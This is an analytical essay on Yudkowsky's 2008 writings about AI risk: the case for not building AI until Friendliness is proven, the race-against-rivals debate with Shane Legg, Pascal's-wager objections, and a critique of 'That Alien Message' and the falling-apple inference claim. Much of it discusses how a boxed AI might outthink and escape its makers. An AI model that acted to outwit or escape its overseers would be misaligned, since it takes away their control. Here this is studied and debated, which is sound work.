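This is thin evidence about real machines. Nobody had written the program, and Yudkowsky admits that the design was barely coherent enough for anyone to predict what it would have done. He also warns that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and one reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a score, and had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves become maximisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are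 not maximisers of this kind, but stood by the insight.

Yudkowsky's experience is good evidence that an intelligent person who cares about the outcome can work on a bad AI design for years without noticing what is wrong with it. It doesn't show that most AI designs would be lethal.

### The lessons he drew

Yudkowsky always wore a seat belt because he knew he could die in a car crash, but he did not feel the same way about the future of humanity. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe everyone out, he assumed a superintelligence would be too clever to go wrong if people survived long enough to build one. He pressed on even after he began to take Friendly AI seriously. He blames this partly on embarrassment, because anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" at a conference of AGI researchers lost all standing.

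Once he grasped that "Nature was allowed to kill me", he drew several conclusions about his own plans.

He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. But an argument for taking a risk doesn't make the risk any smaller.

That is true, but it doesn't show that the reasons were bad. As a commenter called billswift pointed out, people can choose the best available course and still get a bad result. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 95% survival rate has not made a mistake each time a patient dies. To condemn his earlier arguments, Yudkowsky needed to show that he had misjudged the odds in making them.

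Yudkowsky thought they had, because he had made them without knowing how AI designs fail. A builder in that position can't work out how likely his design is to fail, and his estimate will leave out the dangers he hasn't thought of. Other would-be builders counted their ignorance in their own favour. They told Yudkowsky that he couldn't be sure their projects wouldn't work, and he compared them to people who ask how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery.

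It was also not enough to be the most careful project in the field. Yudkowsky realised that he was "not being graded on a curve". If every project falls short of what safety requires, even the most careful one kills everyone.

He concluded that only one policy could have saved him in his earlier state of ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He compared proceeding without that knowledge to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. People can think of many clever arguments for taking the step, but these sound much less clever to someone who has seen the explosion.

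### Does the rule forbid every risk?

Taken literally, the rule would stop almost everything. A commenter called Alex U pointed out that even the water-wheel has a remote chance of leading to humanity's downfall. If inventors had to prove their inventions completely safe, they would theorise for ever while somebody less scrupulous built them anyway.

When Samantha Atkins asked whether a human being could ever be 100% certain that an AGI would not destroy humanity, Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't asking for "Probability 1". He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant, and a mathematical proof that the AI would have that property when it started, assuming that the computer chips worked correctly. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would try to prove before it changed its own code. Another commenter had asked whether he would settle for 99.9% or 99.99%, but he gave no figure.

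The demand for proof makes more sense for a machine that rewrites itself than for a water-wheel. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who defended Yudkowsky's position, noted that the AI would have to keep its goal through something like a trillion steps. If each step had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all of them with a probability of about 37%. If the chance were ten times higher, that probability would drop to about 1 in 22,000. No practical test could distinguish either error rate from zero, but a proof could cover every step at once.

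But a proof applies only under its assumptions. Lara Foster asked who would check Yudkowsky's work, and how he would know that the checkers weren't yes-men. In a separate Less Wrong discussion, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a commenter objected that a proof might contain errors or leave out cases that matter. The commenter thought people should ask how much a safeguard changes the probability of disaster, instead of whether it makes an AI 100% safe.

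Nesov wrote that if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely, someone who knew that their plan had a 1% chance of working should use it. Yudkowsky warmly praised the comment and joked that Nesov was channelling him. The rule therefore allows desperate gambles, provided that the gambler has real grounds for the 1%. Nesov thought this would seldom happen, because someone who understood the problem well enough to know that a plan had a 1% chance could probably find one with a 99% chance.

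This is a much better rule than "never act under uncertainty". But it still requires people to judge when they know enough, and Yudkowsky, by his own account, got that judgement wrong for years. A demanding standard of proof makes it harder for people to fool themselves, but they can still misjudge whether they know enough.

### When waiting is dangerous

The landmine comparison assumes that standing still is safe. In *Why safety is not safe*, rwallace argued that it is not safe for humanity. He feared stagnation and pointed out that more than fifty million people die every year for lack of better technology.

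The deaths alone are a weaker reason for haste than they look. Suppose, generously, that a Friendly superintelligence would prevent all of them from its first day, so that a year's delay would mean about fifty million more deaths. In 2008 there were about 6.7 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This calculation counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

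A more serious danger is that someone else won't wait. Shane Legg raised this in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to solve Friendliness before building an AGI. Legg expected the first powerful AGI to arrive before anyone had solved Friendliness. He also thought people who worked on safety without an actual design to work from would probably miss important things.

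Yudkowsky answered that the two problems could not be separated. What an AI does depends on its whole design, so a builder can't add good behaviour to a finished AI as an extra module. He then described the problem as a "sheer blank wall", meaning that its difficulty doesn't depend on how skilled the builders are, how much time they have or how far ahead of their rivals they are, so a builder who needs twenty years and has ten will fail.

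He admitted that, in theory, people should be able to think about the difficulty of the problem and their rivals at the same time. In practice, he believed, people who worry about rivals lower their estimate of the difficulty until the problem seems solvable in the time available. This is good psychological advice, but it does not answer Legg, who could agree about the difficulty and still expect somebody else's machine to kill everyone first.

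Legg made that point in his next comment. He said Yudkowsky's group was one of many, had chosen a harder version of the problem, and refused to use some of the available methods. Most AI researchers Legg talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligence, Legg would prefer a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He summed up his policy as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

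A critic of the institute had similar doubts about its chances. *SIAI CV critique* lists Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government among the institute's well-funded competitors. It adds that even if the institute built a superintelligence first, the American government would take over the project.

### Would a little more safety help?

Legg's policy seems hard to argue with, since a smaller chance of extinction is better than a larger one. Nesov replied that late safety work would hardly change that chance. He asked Legg to imagine someone who has found the first 100 digits of a secret 150-digit binary key, and who still can't open the lock after finding ten more at the last minute.

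A person with 100 digits has about one chance in a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) of guessing the rest. With 110 digits, the chance is about one in a trillion (2⁴⁰). The extra work makes success about a thousand times more likely, but it is still practically impossible. If Friendliness is like this, both men are right, because Legg's policy improves the odds but not by enough to matter.

But Nesov offered little evidence that Friendliness is all-or-nothing, like a key that is useless if one digit is wrong. He argued, plausibly, that human morality is so complicated that an AI wouldn't come to share it by accident. Even so, an AI that shared most of it wouldn't necessarily be as bad as one that shared none, just as a translation with one wrong word is usually still useful.

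Legg asked for a concrete case in which somebody *shouldn't* try to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Nesov replied that he would be delighted if the leading project agreed to stop and let a safety team solve the whole problem, but he would then call it a Friendly AI project. If the team had only a month and found no workable plan, he didn't think its efforts deserved to be called an increase in safety. This left them disagreeing only about partial solutions that a team had to produce in a hurry.

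Legg and Yudkowsky continued to disagree. A Less Wrong post, *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, quotes Legg's 2009 proposal for an organisation that would fund several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making a design safe once one of the teams was getting somewhere. Legg thought that betting on a single, "highly constrained" horse meant almost certain failure. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it a set of results that would make its AI safe.

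A simple calculation shows why they reached such different conclusions. Suppose a project launched today has a 50% chance of turning out well, and ten more years of research would raise this to 90%. Suppose also that in each of those years a rival has a 5% chance of launching something lethal. Waiting then gives a 0.95¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 54%, chance of a good outcome, which is slightly better than launching today. If the danger from rivals is 7% a year, the chance falls to about 44%, and launching today is better.

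Yudkowsky's premises were much gloomier. If a launch today has only a 0.1% chance of turning out well, and ten years of research would raise this to 10%, waiting is better unless the risk from rivals exceeds about 37% a year. A builder who believes these numbers can decide not to launch without thinking much about rivals.

He still can't ignore his rivals. With these more pessimistic numbers, the chance of a good outcome is about 6% if the danger from rivals is 5% a year, but only about 1% if it is 20%. Although rivals hardly affect his decision whether to launch, they greatly affect whether anyone survives, so he has a strong reason to persuade them to slow down, or to help them build something safer if partial safety is possible.

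Yudkowsky gave his view of rivals in reply to a commenter called Yvain, who had argued that a careful builder should keep researching safety only until the last moment at which he could still win the race. Yudkowsky thought he had more time than that implied. From his own experience, which he admitted was a single data point, he guessed that anyone clever enough to get close to building an AGI would soon see the danger and stop, and that those who failed to see it wouldn't be clever enough to succeed. He called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

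This was not much to rely on. A reader called William Quixote replied about four years later that clever people can have different values and may be willing to risk other people's lives. They may also work for institutions that push them to continue. Both points seem right, and neither requires anyone to be stupid. Yudkowsky later wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he could see no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak AI systems. If that is so, a builder who waits until it is safe to proceed avoids causing a disaster himself but does not stop others from causing one.

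### Pass, fail and the outcomes in between

Yudkowsky described the wall as "Pass-fail". Tim Tyler, commenting about two years after the main exchange, considered it common sense that there was a range of possible outcomes, some better for existing people than others. For example, he thought machines might keep some humans around out of historical interest. He thought it much more likely that AI would collect the world's wealth and distribute it very unevenly than that a bug would lead to an accidental takeover. He didn't rule out a wall, and mentioned a 2008 survey that he said put the risk of hitting one before 2100 at 5%.

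An anonymous reader answered that there were a thousand ways to lose, and that any future in which six billion people died was one of them. The reader added that very few possible minds would care even slightly about keeping people alive. Tyler replied that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts don't fly either, but that this isn't very relevant to someone planning a flight. Engineers don't assemble aircraft at random. The reader pointed out that many individual faults can still bring down a plane.

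Extinction is pass or fail, but a future that people survive can be better or worse, and a builder who forgets this may choose badly. Suppose one plan has a 20% chance of producing a Friendly superintelligence and an 80% chance of killing everyone. A second plan has a 10% chance of producing a Friendly superintelligence and a 90% chance of a poor future that people survive. Somebody who counts only Friendly AI as a pass will choose the first. Tyler warned that belief in a blank wall could lead people to gamble on getting over it.

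His objection matters only if tolerable outcomes in the middle are reasonably likely. Yudkowsky's side needed them to be rare, and again argued that the target is small. Neither side could measure how builders' mistakes would be distributed. The 747 comparison weakens any argument that simply counts possible minds, because the outcome depends on which minds people are likely to build.

Another reader, homunq, doubted that there would be a single examination. He expected researchers to build AIs with IQs of 10, then 20, then 30, and to learn a great deal about keeping them stable before they came close to building a dangerous one. "We will stub our toe many times", he wrote, before we can do anything worse. Nick Tarleton asked how confident he was that there would be no "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to overwhelming intelligence too fast for people to respond.

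Ben Goertzel also recognized that the institute's argument depended on a hard takeoff. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010) replied to critics of his own AGI project who shared the institute's views. According to the extracts in *Ben Goertzel*, a Less Wrong thread about the post, he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but found no clear logical argument for the institute's position. He therefore put one together himself, and it included the premise that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff. Without a hard takeoff, builders could make some of their mistakes on machines too weak to kill them, and waiting for proof would be much harder to justify.

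### Is this Pascal's wager?

Phil Goetz, another commenter, thought the argument was becoming a version of Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Blaise Pascal's most famous argument for believing in God is that if heaven is infinitely good, even a tiny chance of getting there outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. Goetz suspected that Yudkowsky was similarly using the enormous harm of destroying the world to justify work on Friendly AI, however unlikely the disaster was. He felt that Pascal's argument was invalid but found it hard to explain why.

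Tarleton saw two problems with Pascal's wager. Pascal had no more reason to think that God rewards Christians than that God rewards only non-Christians. Also, anybody who promises a large enough reward can exploit a person who accepts the wager. Tarleton thought neither problem applied to Friendly AI.

His first reason is less decisive than he thought. Safety work could conceivably make a disaster more likely, for instance by helping people build a dangerous AGI sooner. Yudkowsky had just told Legg that Friendly AI problems *were* AGI problems, so progress on one might well be progress on the other. But unlike Pascal, who had no way to find evidence about God's preferences, researchers can look for evidence about whether their work is helping or hurting.

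Carl Shulman gave a better reply by comparing AI with asteroids. People know roughly how likely an asteroid impact is and how to spend money on preventing one. If the risk from AI were small enough, it would make sense to ignore it and spend the money on asteroids. So somebody can take extinction very seriously and still care how probable each cause of it is. Goetz objected that an asteroid would destroy only the Earth, whereas an AI might convert everything within its reach into paper clips and prevent life from arising elsewhere. That makes the AI disaster worse, but not infinitely worse, so if it were improbable enough, the money would still be better spent on asteroids.

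Yudkowsky's argument therefore isn't Pascal's wager if he had good reason to think the probability was substantial. He believed it was, since he thought a careless project would almost inevitably end in disaster if it succeeded in building a superintelligence. A commenter, Pete, found this absurd. He asked why nobody in these stories ever cut the power or blew up the machine, and said that an AI able to avoid detection, win people over and survive their attacks was far beyond what was realistic for a first attempt. Tarleton replied with three links, including one to *That Alien Message*.

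## How was a faster mind supposed to outthink its makers on little evidence?

Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* for people who couldn't see how an AI shut inside a computer might outwit its builders. In the story, humans are in the AI's position. They receive a little data from outside their universe, think about it for a very long time, and come to understand the senders far better than the senders understand them. For most of the story, Yudkowsky lets readers believe it is about contact with aliens, and at least one reader admitted to being completely surprised.

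### A picture in the stars

The story is set on an Earth where genetic selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand could be an Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, one of them becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars lie at very different distances, yet the changes keep a regular beat when seen from Earth and only from Earth, so something seems to be aiming them here. Scientists record each change as a binary digit, or bit.

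They soon find patterns. If they divide the bits into groups of 32, the first two groups differ in only seven places. Two random groups would differ in about sixteen, and would match this closely only about once in a thousand tries. After nearly five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the stream starts to roughly repeat itself. That suggests a grid with 512 groups per row, where each group resembles its neighbours, as points in a photograph do. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

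The next grid doesn't arrive for ten years. By then, the two surviving theories are that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space and that it describes a cellular automaton, like Conway's Game of Life. Anyone can make a complicated theory fit data they have already seen, so the scientists test their ideas on bright students who haven't seen the message. The students build a model from the first 32 rows and check how well it predicts the other 224.

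The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to settle the question. The grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. The third grid arrives ten years later, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. So after three grids, or frames, the humans have worked out the main laws of motion in another universe, though not all of its physics.

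Thousands of years later, the humans can see that the objects include creatures with tentacles, who are patiently trying to teach them the word "rock". The humans conclude that the creatures are rather stupid and that the Earth is a simulation running on their computer. The humans stand for the AI, and the creatures for its makers. The humans completely outwit the creatures within three of the creatures' days, which last half a billion years for the humans.

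### Sixty-one billion to one

Yudkowsky ends the story by saying that the makers never realised what it meant "that we were smarter than them, and thought faster". Thinking faster gives a mind more time to consider each piece of evidence, and using evidence efficiently lets it learn more from each piece. These advantages are separate, but the humans in the story have both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

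Yudkowsky doesn't say how much faster the humans think than their makers, but the ratio follows from his figures. If half a billion years, or about 183 billion days, pass for the humans during three days outside, they live about 61 billion times faster.

Ten human years therefore last about five thousandths of a second for the makers, who must be sending about 190 frames a second. To them, this is fairly smooth video. At 4,194,304 bits a frame, it carries about 800 million bits a second. The message seems slow to the humans only because they have ten years to study each frame. They receive the first three frames within about a hundredth of a second of the makers' time, much less than the blink of an eye.

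One commenter under *That Alien Message* called this difference in speed "completely unrealistic", but thought it useful for showing that a machine need not think at a human pace. The story's point still holds if the difference is smaller, though it is weaker. In three days of its makers' time, a mind running a million times faster than they do would have about 8,200 years to think. At a thousand times faster, it would have about eight years. That is still a long time to study them, and it bears on the first-try claim because people can correct only what they notice in time.

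But thinking faster doesn't make new evidence arrive any sooner. Another commenter pointed out that the humans learn the laws of physics from three frames, then little more than how to say "rock" from the next hundred thousand. Those frames take a million years to arrive for the humans, or just under nine minutes for the makers. Most of them repeat what the humans already know, and faster thinking can't extract new information from them.

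A third commenter doubted that even a brilliant AI could learn enough from past experiments, and noted that new ones might need better instruments and time to run. In the story, an experiment that took the makers one second would keep the humans waiting for about 1,900 years. A fast mind can plan while it waits, but thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction in the outside world.

### How much a bit can tell

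The essay is mainly about the other advantage, efficient use of evidence. Yudkowsky gave three limits on what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data.

The first is that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that each hypothesis predicts definitely whether the next bit will be 1 or 0, and that those predicting 1 have a total probability of *p*. If the bit is 1, it eliminates the others, which have a probability of 1 − *p*. If it is 0, it eliminates *p*. On average, it eliminates

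*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The average share of probability that a bit eliminates is largest when *p*, the chance that the bit is 1, is one half. The average is then also one half. A surprising bit can eliminate far more. If *p* is 1%, a bit of 1 eliminates 99% of the probability, but that happens only one time in a hundred, and the average is just under 2%.

*n* bits of evidence can single out at most one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses. Yudkowsky gave an example in his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*. Finding the right answer among 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates would still pass every test.

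By this measure, the first frame is enormous. Nobody will ever have 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ theories to choose between, since that number has more than 1.2 million digits.

The second limit lowers this figure, because a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. If 99% of the frame were repetition, about 42,000 bits would remain, or roughly two pages of typing at eight bits a character. Many of these bits would describe particular objects and where they happened to be, but the rest would leave plenty of room for laws of physics, if the laws are short.

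The third limit is that a bit carries information only about things it is correlated with across the worlds the observer thinks possible. A commenter, Nick, doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many kinds of alien might have filmed the same thing. Another commenter, Marcello, replied by listing what the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the make-up of the rock and the colours that the camera's owners could see. Nick answered that this would still leave a wide range of possible psychologies. That seems right, because even a billion bits of video could lack the information needed to manipulate whoever filmed it.

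Yudkowsky's ideal for using evidence is *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. As data arrive, Bayesian updating removes the programs that predicted something else and redistributes their probability among the rest. If the 100-bit and 110-bit programs both fit all the data so far, the shorter one is still 1,024 times as probable.

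No real machine can run every possible program to find the next prediction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will run for ever without producing one. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those containing an Earth where the stars flicker in the right order. Any bit with even the slightest correlation to the senders' world would then reveal something about it. One commenter objected that this works only if the universe follows computable rules, which nobody has shown. Another replied that our own universe, which an AI in a box would be trying to understand, seems computable as far as present science needs.

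Compared with this ideal, the civilisation in the story is wasteful, and real scientists are far more so. Yudkowsky thought that when people heard deduction was "bounded", they assumed the bound was moderate by everyday standards. He wrote that a supernova's power is also bounded, but is still far too great for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone.

This is a sound reply to anyone who finds it reassuring merely that a limit exists. But a very high limit doesn't show that any real mind can get near it. Yudkowsky wanted to say that even a superintelligence would never come "remotely close" to using its evidence efficiently. He held back because he didn't trust himself to set limits for such a mind, though he was willing to bet on the claim at moderate odds.

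A real mind may fall far short of the ideal, because each extra bit in the length of a hypothesis doubles the number of hypotheses to check. In the same amount of time, a mind 61 billion times faster than ours could check every hypothesis up to about 36 bits longer than we could, which is four or five typed characters. Speed alone therefore adds very little to a blind search. The humans in the story succeed because they search cleverly, looking for simple equations and for parts of the grid that depend on one another, and because their mathematicians have already invented many of the structures they need.

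### Einstein and the slowness of science

Yudkowsky had spent the previous days arguing that real scientists waste evidence too. In *Faster Than Science*, posted on 20 May 2008, he calls academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence". Scientists may change their minds because of prejudice, or because their colleagues have changed theirs. When this leads them to the wrong view, they need extra evidence to correct it. Some debates continue for decades after the evidence should have settled them, because one side has the academic power to keep demanding more.

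He also thought people paid too little attention to where hypotheses come from. 32 bits can specify about four billion equations. If all are equally likely at first, it takes about 29 bits of evidence to raise the right one to a probability of 10%, but only about six more to raise it from 10% to 90%. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find a theory worth testing. Science has strict rules for testing theories but hardly any for this earlier step.

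Yudkowsky's example was general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. In 1919, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if observations of an eclipse contradicted it. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this reply in *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argues that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick the right equations out of a vast number of wrong ones, and that it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to notice them but too little to be confident in them.

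Hanson objected in a comment that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, and that Einstein might have been "a lucky draw from the same process". If 6,000 physicists each back a different theory, the evidence only has to narrow the field to those 6,000 for one physicist to be right, which takes about 13 fewer bits than singling out one theory. If general relativity needed about 29 bits, as Yudkowsky supposed for the sake of argument, luck could account for nearly half of them. It couldn't easily account for all of them, and Yudkowsky later added that Einstein had won several times in a row. A fast enough machine wouldn't need this kind of luck, since it could try all 6,000 theories itself.

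*Einstein's Speed*, which appeared the day before *That Alien Message*, explains what evidence Einstein used to find general relativity. Astronomers already knew of a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used this only as a final check and worked mainly from the other laws of physics. He had already built one theory on the principle that people in a closed room can't tell how fast the room is moving. He then tried to extend the principle to acceleration, so that nobody in the room could tell whether it was accelerating one way or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. Another clue was that an object's resistance to being pushed always matches the pull of gravity on it. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and it gave the right orbit for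 Mercury.

Yudkowsky then imagines an Earth without Einstein. Its physicists patch Newton's theory to fit Mercury, patch it again when clocks in aeroplanes run at unexpected speeds, and then find one simple equation that replaces the patches. They insist that nobody could have found it from Mercury alone, "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence", although in our world Einstein found it from even less evidence.

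But Einstein had a great deal of other evidence. He knew the equations of electricity and magnetism, the conservation laws and the results of many careful experiments on motion and gravity. Yudkowsky himself describes Einstein as someone who used the data he already had more effectively. The example is good evidence that scientists can sometimes go a long way without new data, but much weaker evidence that a mind with no other knowledge could go as far from a few pictures. Yudkowsky also warns that people remember whoever reached the answer first, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. He advises relying on it only when experiments are too costly or too dangerous.

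The next two essays are about treating Einstein as the upper limit of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, posted on 23 May, Yudkowsky describes a diagram from his lectures. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of a line, with the last two very close together, and the line continues far to the right. When he showed it in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he was thinking of brain design, and Einstein's brain has all the same parts as the village idiot's.

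The diagram makes it easy to imagine minds far beyond Einstein's, but it isn't evidence of what they could do. The small differences in design between Einstein and other people made a very large difference to physics, so distance along the line is a poor guide to ability. Yudkowsky admitted that he got his sense of scale from science fiction, and that arguing from it would be a fallacy. His better evidence is that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers, so they are unlikely to be close to the best possible design for doing physics.

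*Einstein's Superpowers*, from later that month, makes the same point about Einstein's reputation. Yudkowsky thought many people had the raw ability to do comparable work, but never chose an important enough problem, found a good approach to it, and worked on it for years. If ordinary methods explain what Einstein did, a machine could use them too.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky says that a "Bayesian superintelligence" connected to a webcam would invent general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He says the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one, compared with Newton's mechanics. People can easily remember this sentence, the most famous in the essay, as the stronger claim that the machine would believe the theory.

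The number of frames matters because one frame shows only where the apple is, and two show how far it has moved. It takes three to show that it is speeding up. If the apple's height in three evenly spaced frames is *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, its acceleration is

(*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁) / *t*²,

where *t* is the time between frames. In the story, the third grid is important for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also says, more tentatively, that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. Although a still picture can't show motion, a bent blade suggests that something is pulling it down while its stiffness holds it up.

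The main claim is more or less impressive depending on what it means to consider a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so an ideal reasoner would already give some version of general relativity a very small probability before it saw an apple. The claim is interesting only for a machine with limited time and memory, which has to choose what to think about. Even that machine needs about 20 fewer bits of evidence if it can examine a million theories at once, because the right one only has to be among them.

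Yudkowsky thinks a faster mind could do this because people could, given enough time. He says that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame of video, and certainly would if its average IQ were 140. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. Mathematicians might likewise have invented calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball speed up, and the idea of a flat picture of a solid world without ever seeing such a picture. Critics have disputed even this modest version of the claim.

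### What the story takes for granted

Yudkowsky gives his humans several advantages that an AI might not have, beginning with the labour of a whole civilisation. In *Einstein's Speed* he guessed that at least 6,000 potential Einsteins were alive in 2008. At the story's rate of one in a thousand, a population of the same size would have more than six million, all working 61 billion times faster than their makers. A sceptical commenter called bambi put the population's total thinking power at 10²³ times one person's. The story's own figures give about 4 × 10²⁰ for 6.7 billion people, which is 250 times less but hardly changes the complaint. Bambi suggested the moral was that people shouldn't build such a thing and then ignore what it was doing.

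In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explains that he used a civilisation because readers wouldn't put themselves in the place of a machine. They would picture "a ghost in a box" that couldn't interpret a flat picture because nobody had told it how. On whether a single superintelligence could do everything in the story, he calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month. Nobody comes near this, which he blames on the design of the human brain. The calculation doesn't show that any mind could have insights at that rate.

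A commenter called Caledonian argued that the humans in the story can decode the message only because they grew up with rich experience of a physical world. If somebody copied Einstein's mind into a very fast computer and showed him one frame every ten years, Caledonian wrote, "he'll just go mad and die". Another reader noted that the story's scientists can start from their own physics and modify it until it fits. A newly built AI might have no physics of its own to modify. But a third reader observed that an AI that could read the internet would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and wouldn't need to work everything out from a few pictures.

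The story also relies on the humans' patience. They keep the project going for millions of years, with most of the species frozen and a crew of nine cloned geniuses in charge. No generation loses interest, and no faction tells the makers what is going on. No human society has ever been so united for so long. A single AI might find unity easier, since it would have nobody to disagree with. But the story's scientists are so reliable because they compete, work in separate groups and test one another's theories on people who haven't seen the data, and a single AI might lack those checks.

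The makers let the simulation run without looking closely at what happens inside it, which gives the humans ten years for every frame. Real builders pay for their computers and can slow a program down, pause it or inspect it. They might not understand what they found, particularly if the program was cleverer than they were, but the makers in the story never try.

Finally, the humans' speed and cleverness enable them to outwit their makers, but they are dangerous only because they also want to get free and are willing to act against them. A commenter who posted as Unknown thought real people in this position would be careful and would probably want to leave the simulation, but would be happy to cooperate with whoever was running it. A later reader disagreed, because the makers could switch off the humans' world at any moment and might resist giving up that power. Neither could settle the question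 from the story, because Yudkowsky decides what the humans in it want.

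## Can so much be inferred from so little?

Yudkowsky did not calculate what a webcam could measure in three frames of a falling apple, but it is a short calculation. An ordinary webcam takes about 30 frames a second. The apple is speeding up, so it falls farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The difference is *gt*², or about 1.1 centimetres, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second per second) and *t* is a thirtieth of a second.

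Suppose each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, so the camera can misplace the apple by up to half a millimetre in each frame. The middle frame counts twice in the formula for acceleration, so the errors can total as much as two millimetres, or nearly 20% of the difference. Three frames are therefore enough to show that the apple is accelerating and to give a rough estimate of its acceleration.

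Three frames of a falling apple can't show whether Newton or Einstein was right about the cause of the fall. At the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly *GM*/(*Rc*²), or about seven parts in ten billion, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Over three frames, that difference would change the apple's predicted position by less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help, because Newton's theory can fit any acceleration with the right value for the Earth's mass, and a machine that has seen only an apple would have no separate measurement of that mass.

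The machine doesn't know the frame rate or the size of a pixel either, so it could measure the acceleration only as about 11 pixels per frame per frame. If it had thought every value from 100 pixels upwards to 100 pixels downwards equally likely, this would narrow the range about fifty-fold, which takes between five and six bits of evidence. In *Einstein’s Arrogance*, Yudkowsky supposed that singling out general relativity takes about 29 bits. A machine could learn more from the colours, shadows and textures in a video, but not from the fall itself.

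### A physicist's objections

In April 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that Newton's gravity would be near the top of a superintelligence's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky had made the weaker claim that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal knew about this weaker reading but thought it empty, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations without having deduced anything.

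titotal granted that a clever machine could learn a lot from its first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two of them, marks near its centre would move more than marks near its edge. Some would vanish on one side while new ones appeared on the other. From this the machine might guess that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and the twenty-first frame of a fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty. Nor does a larger file always contain more useful evidence. With the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one.

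The apples even seem to count against Newton's theory that all masses attract one another, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. titotal calculated that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and would take five days to collide in empty space. The force is about right, but titotal forgot to divide it by the mass of an apple, so the acceleration is about ten times too small. The apples would really meet in a little over a day. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but it took a deliberate experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

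A machine that saw only the apple could also explain its fall more simply than Newton did. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the machine would have to suppose that a body outside the picture was about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. It would also have to guess that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, although the force changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. One commenter replied that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading outwards covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed, but asked what in three frames would suggest that the force varied with distance at all.

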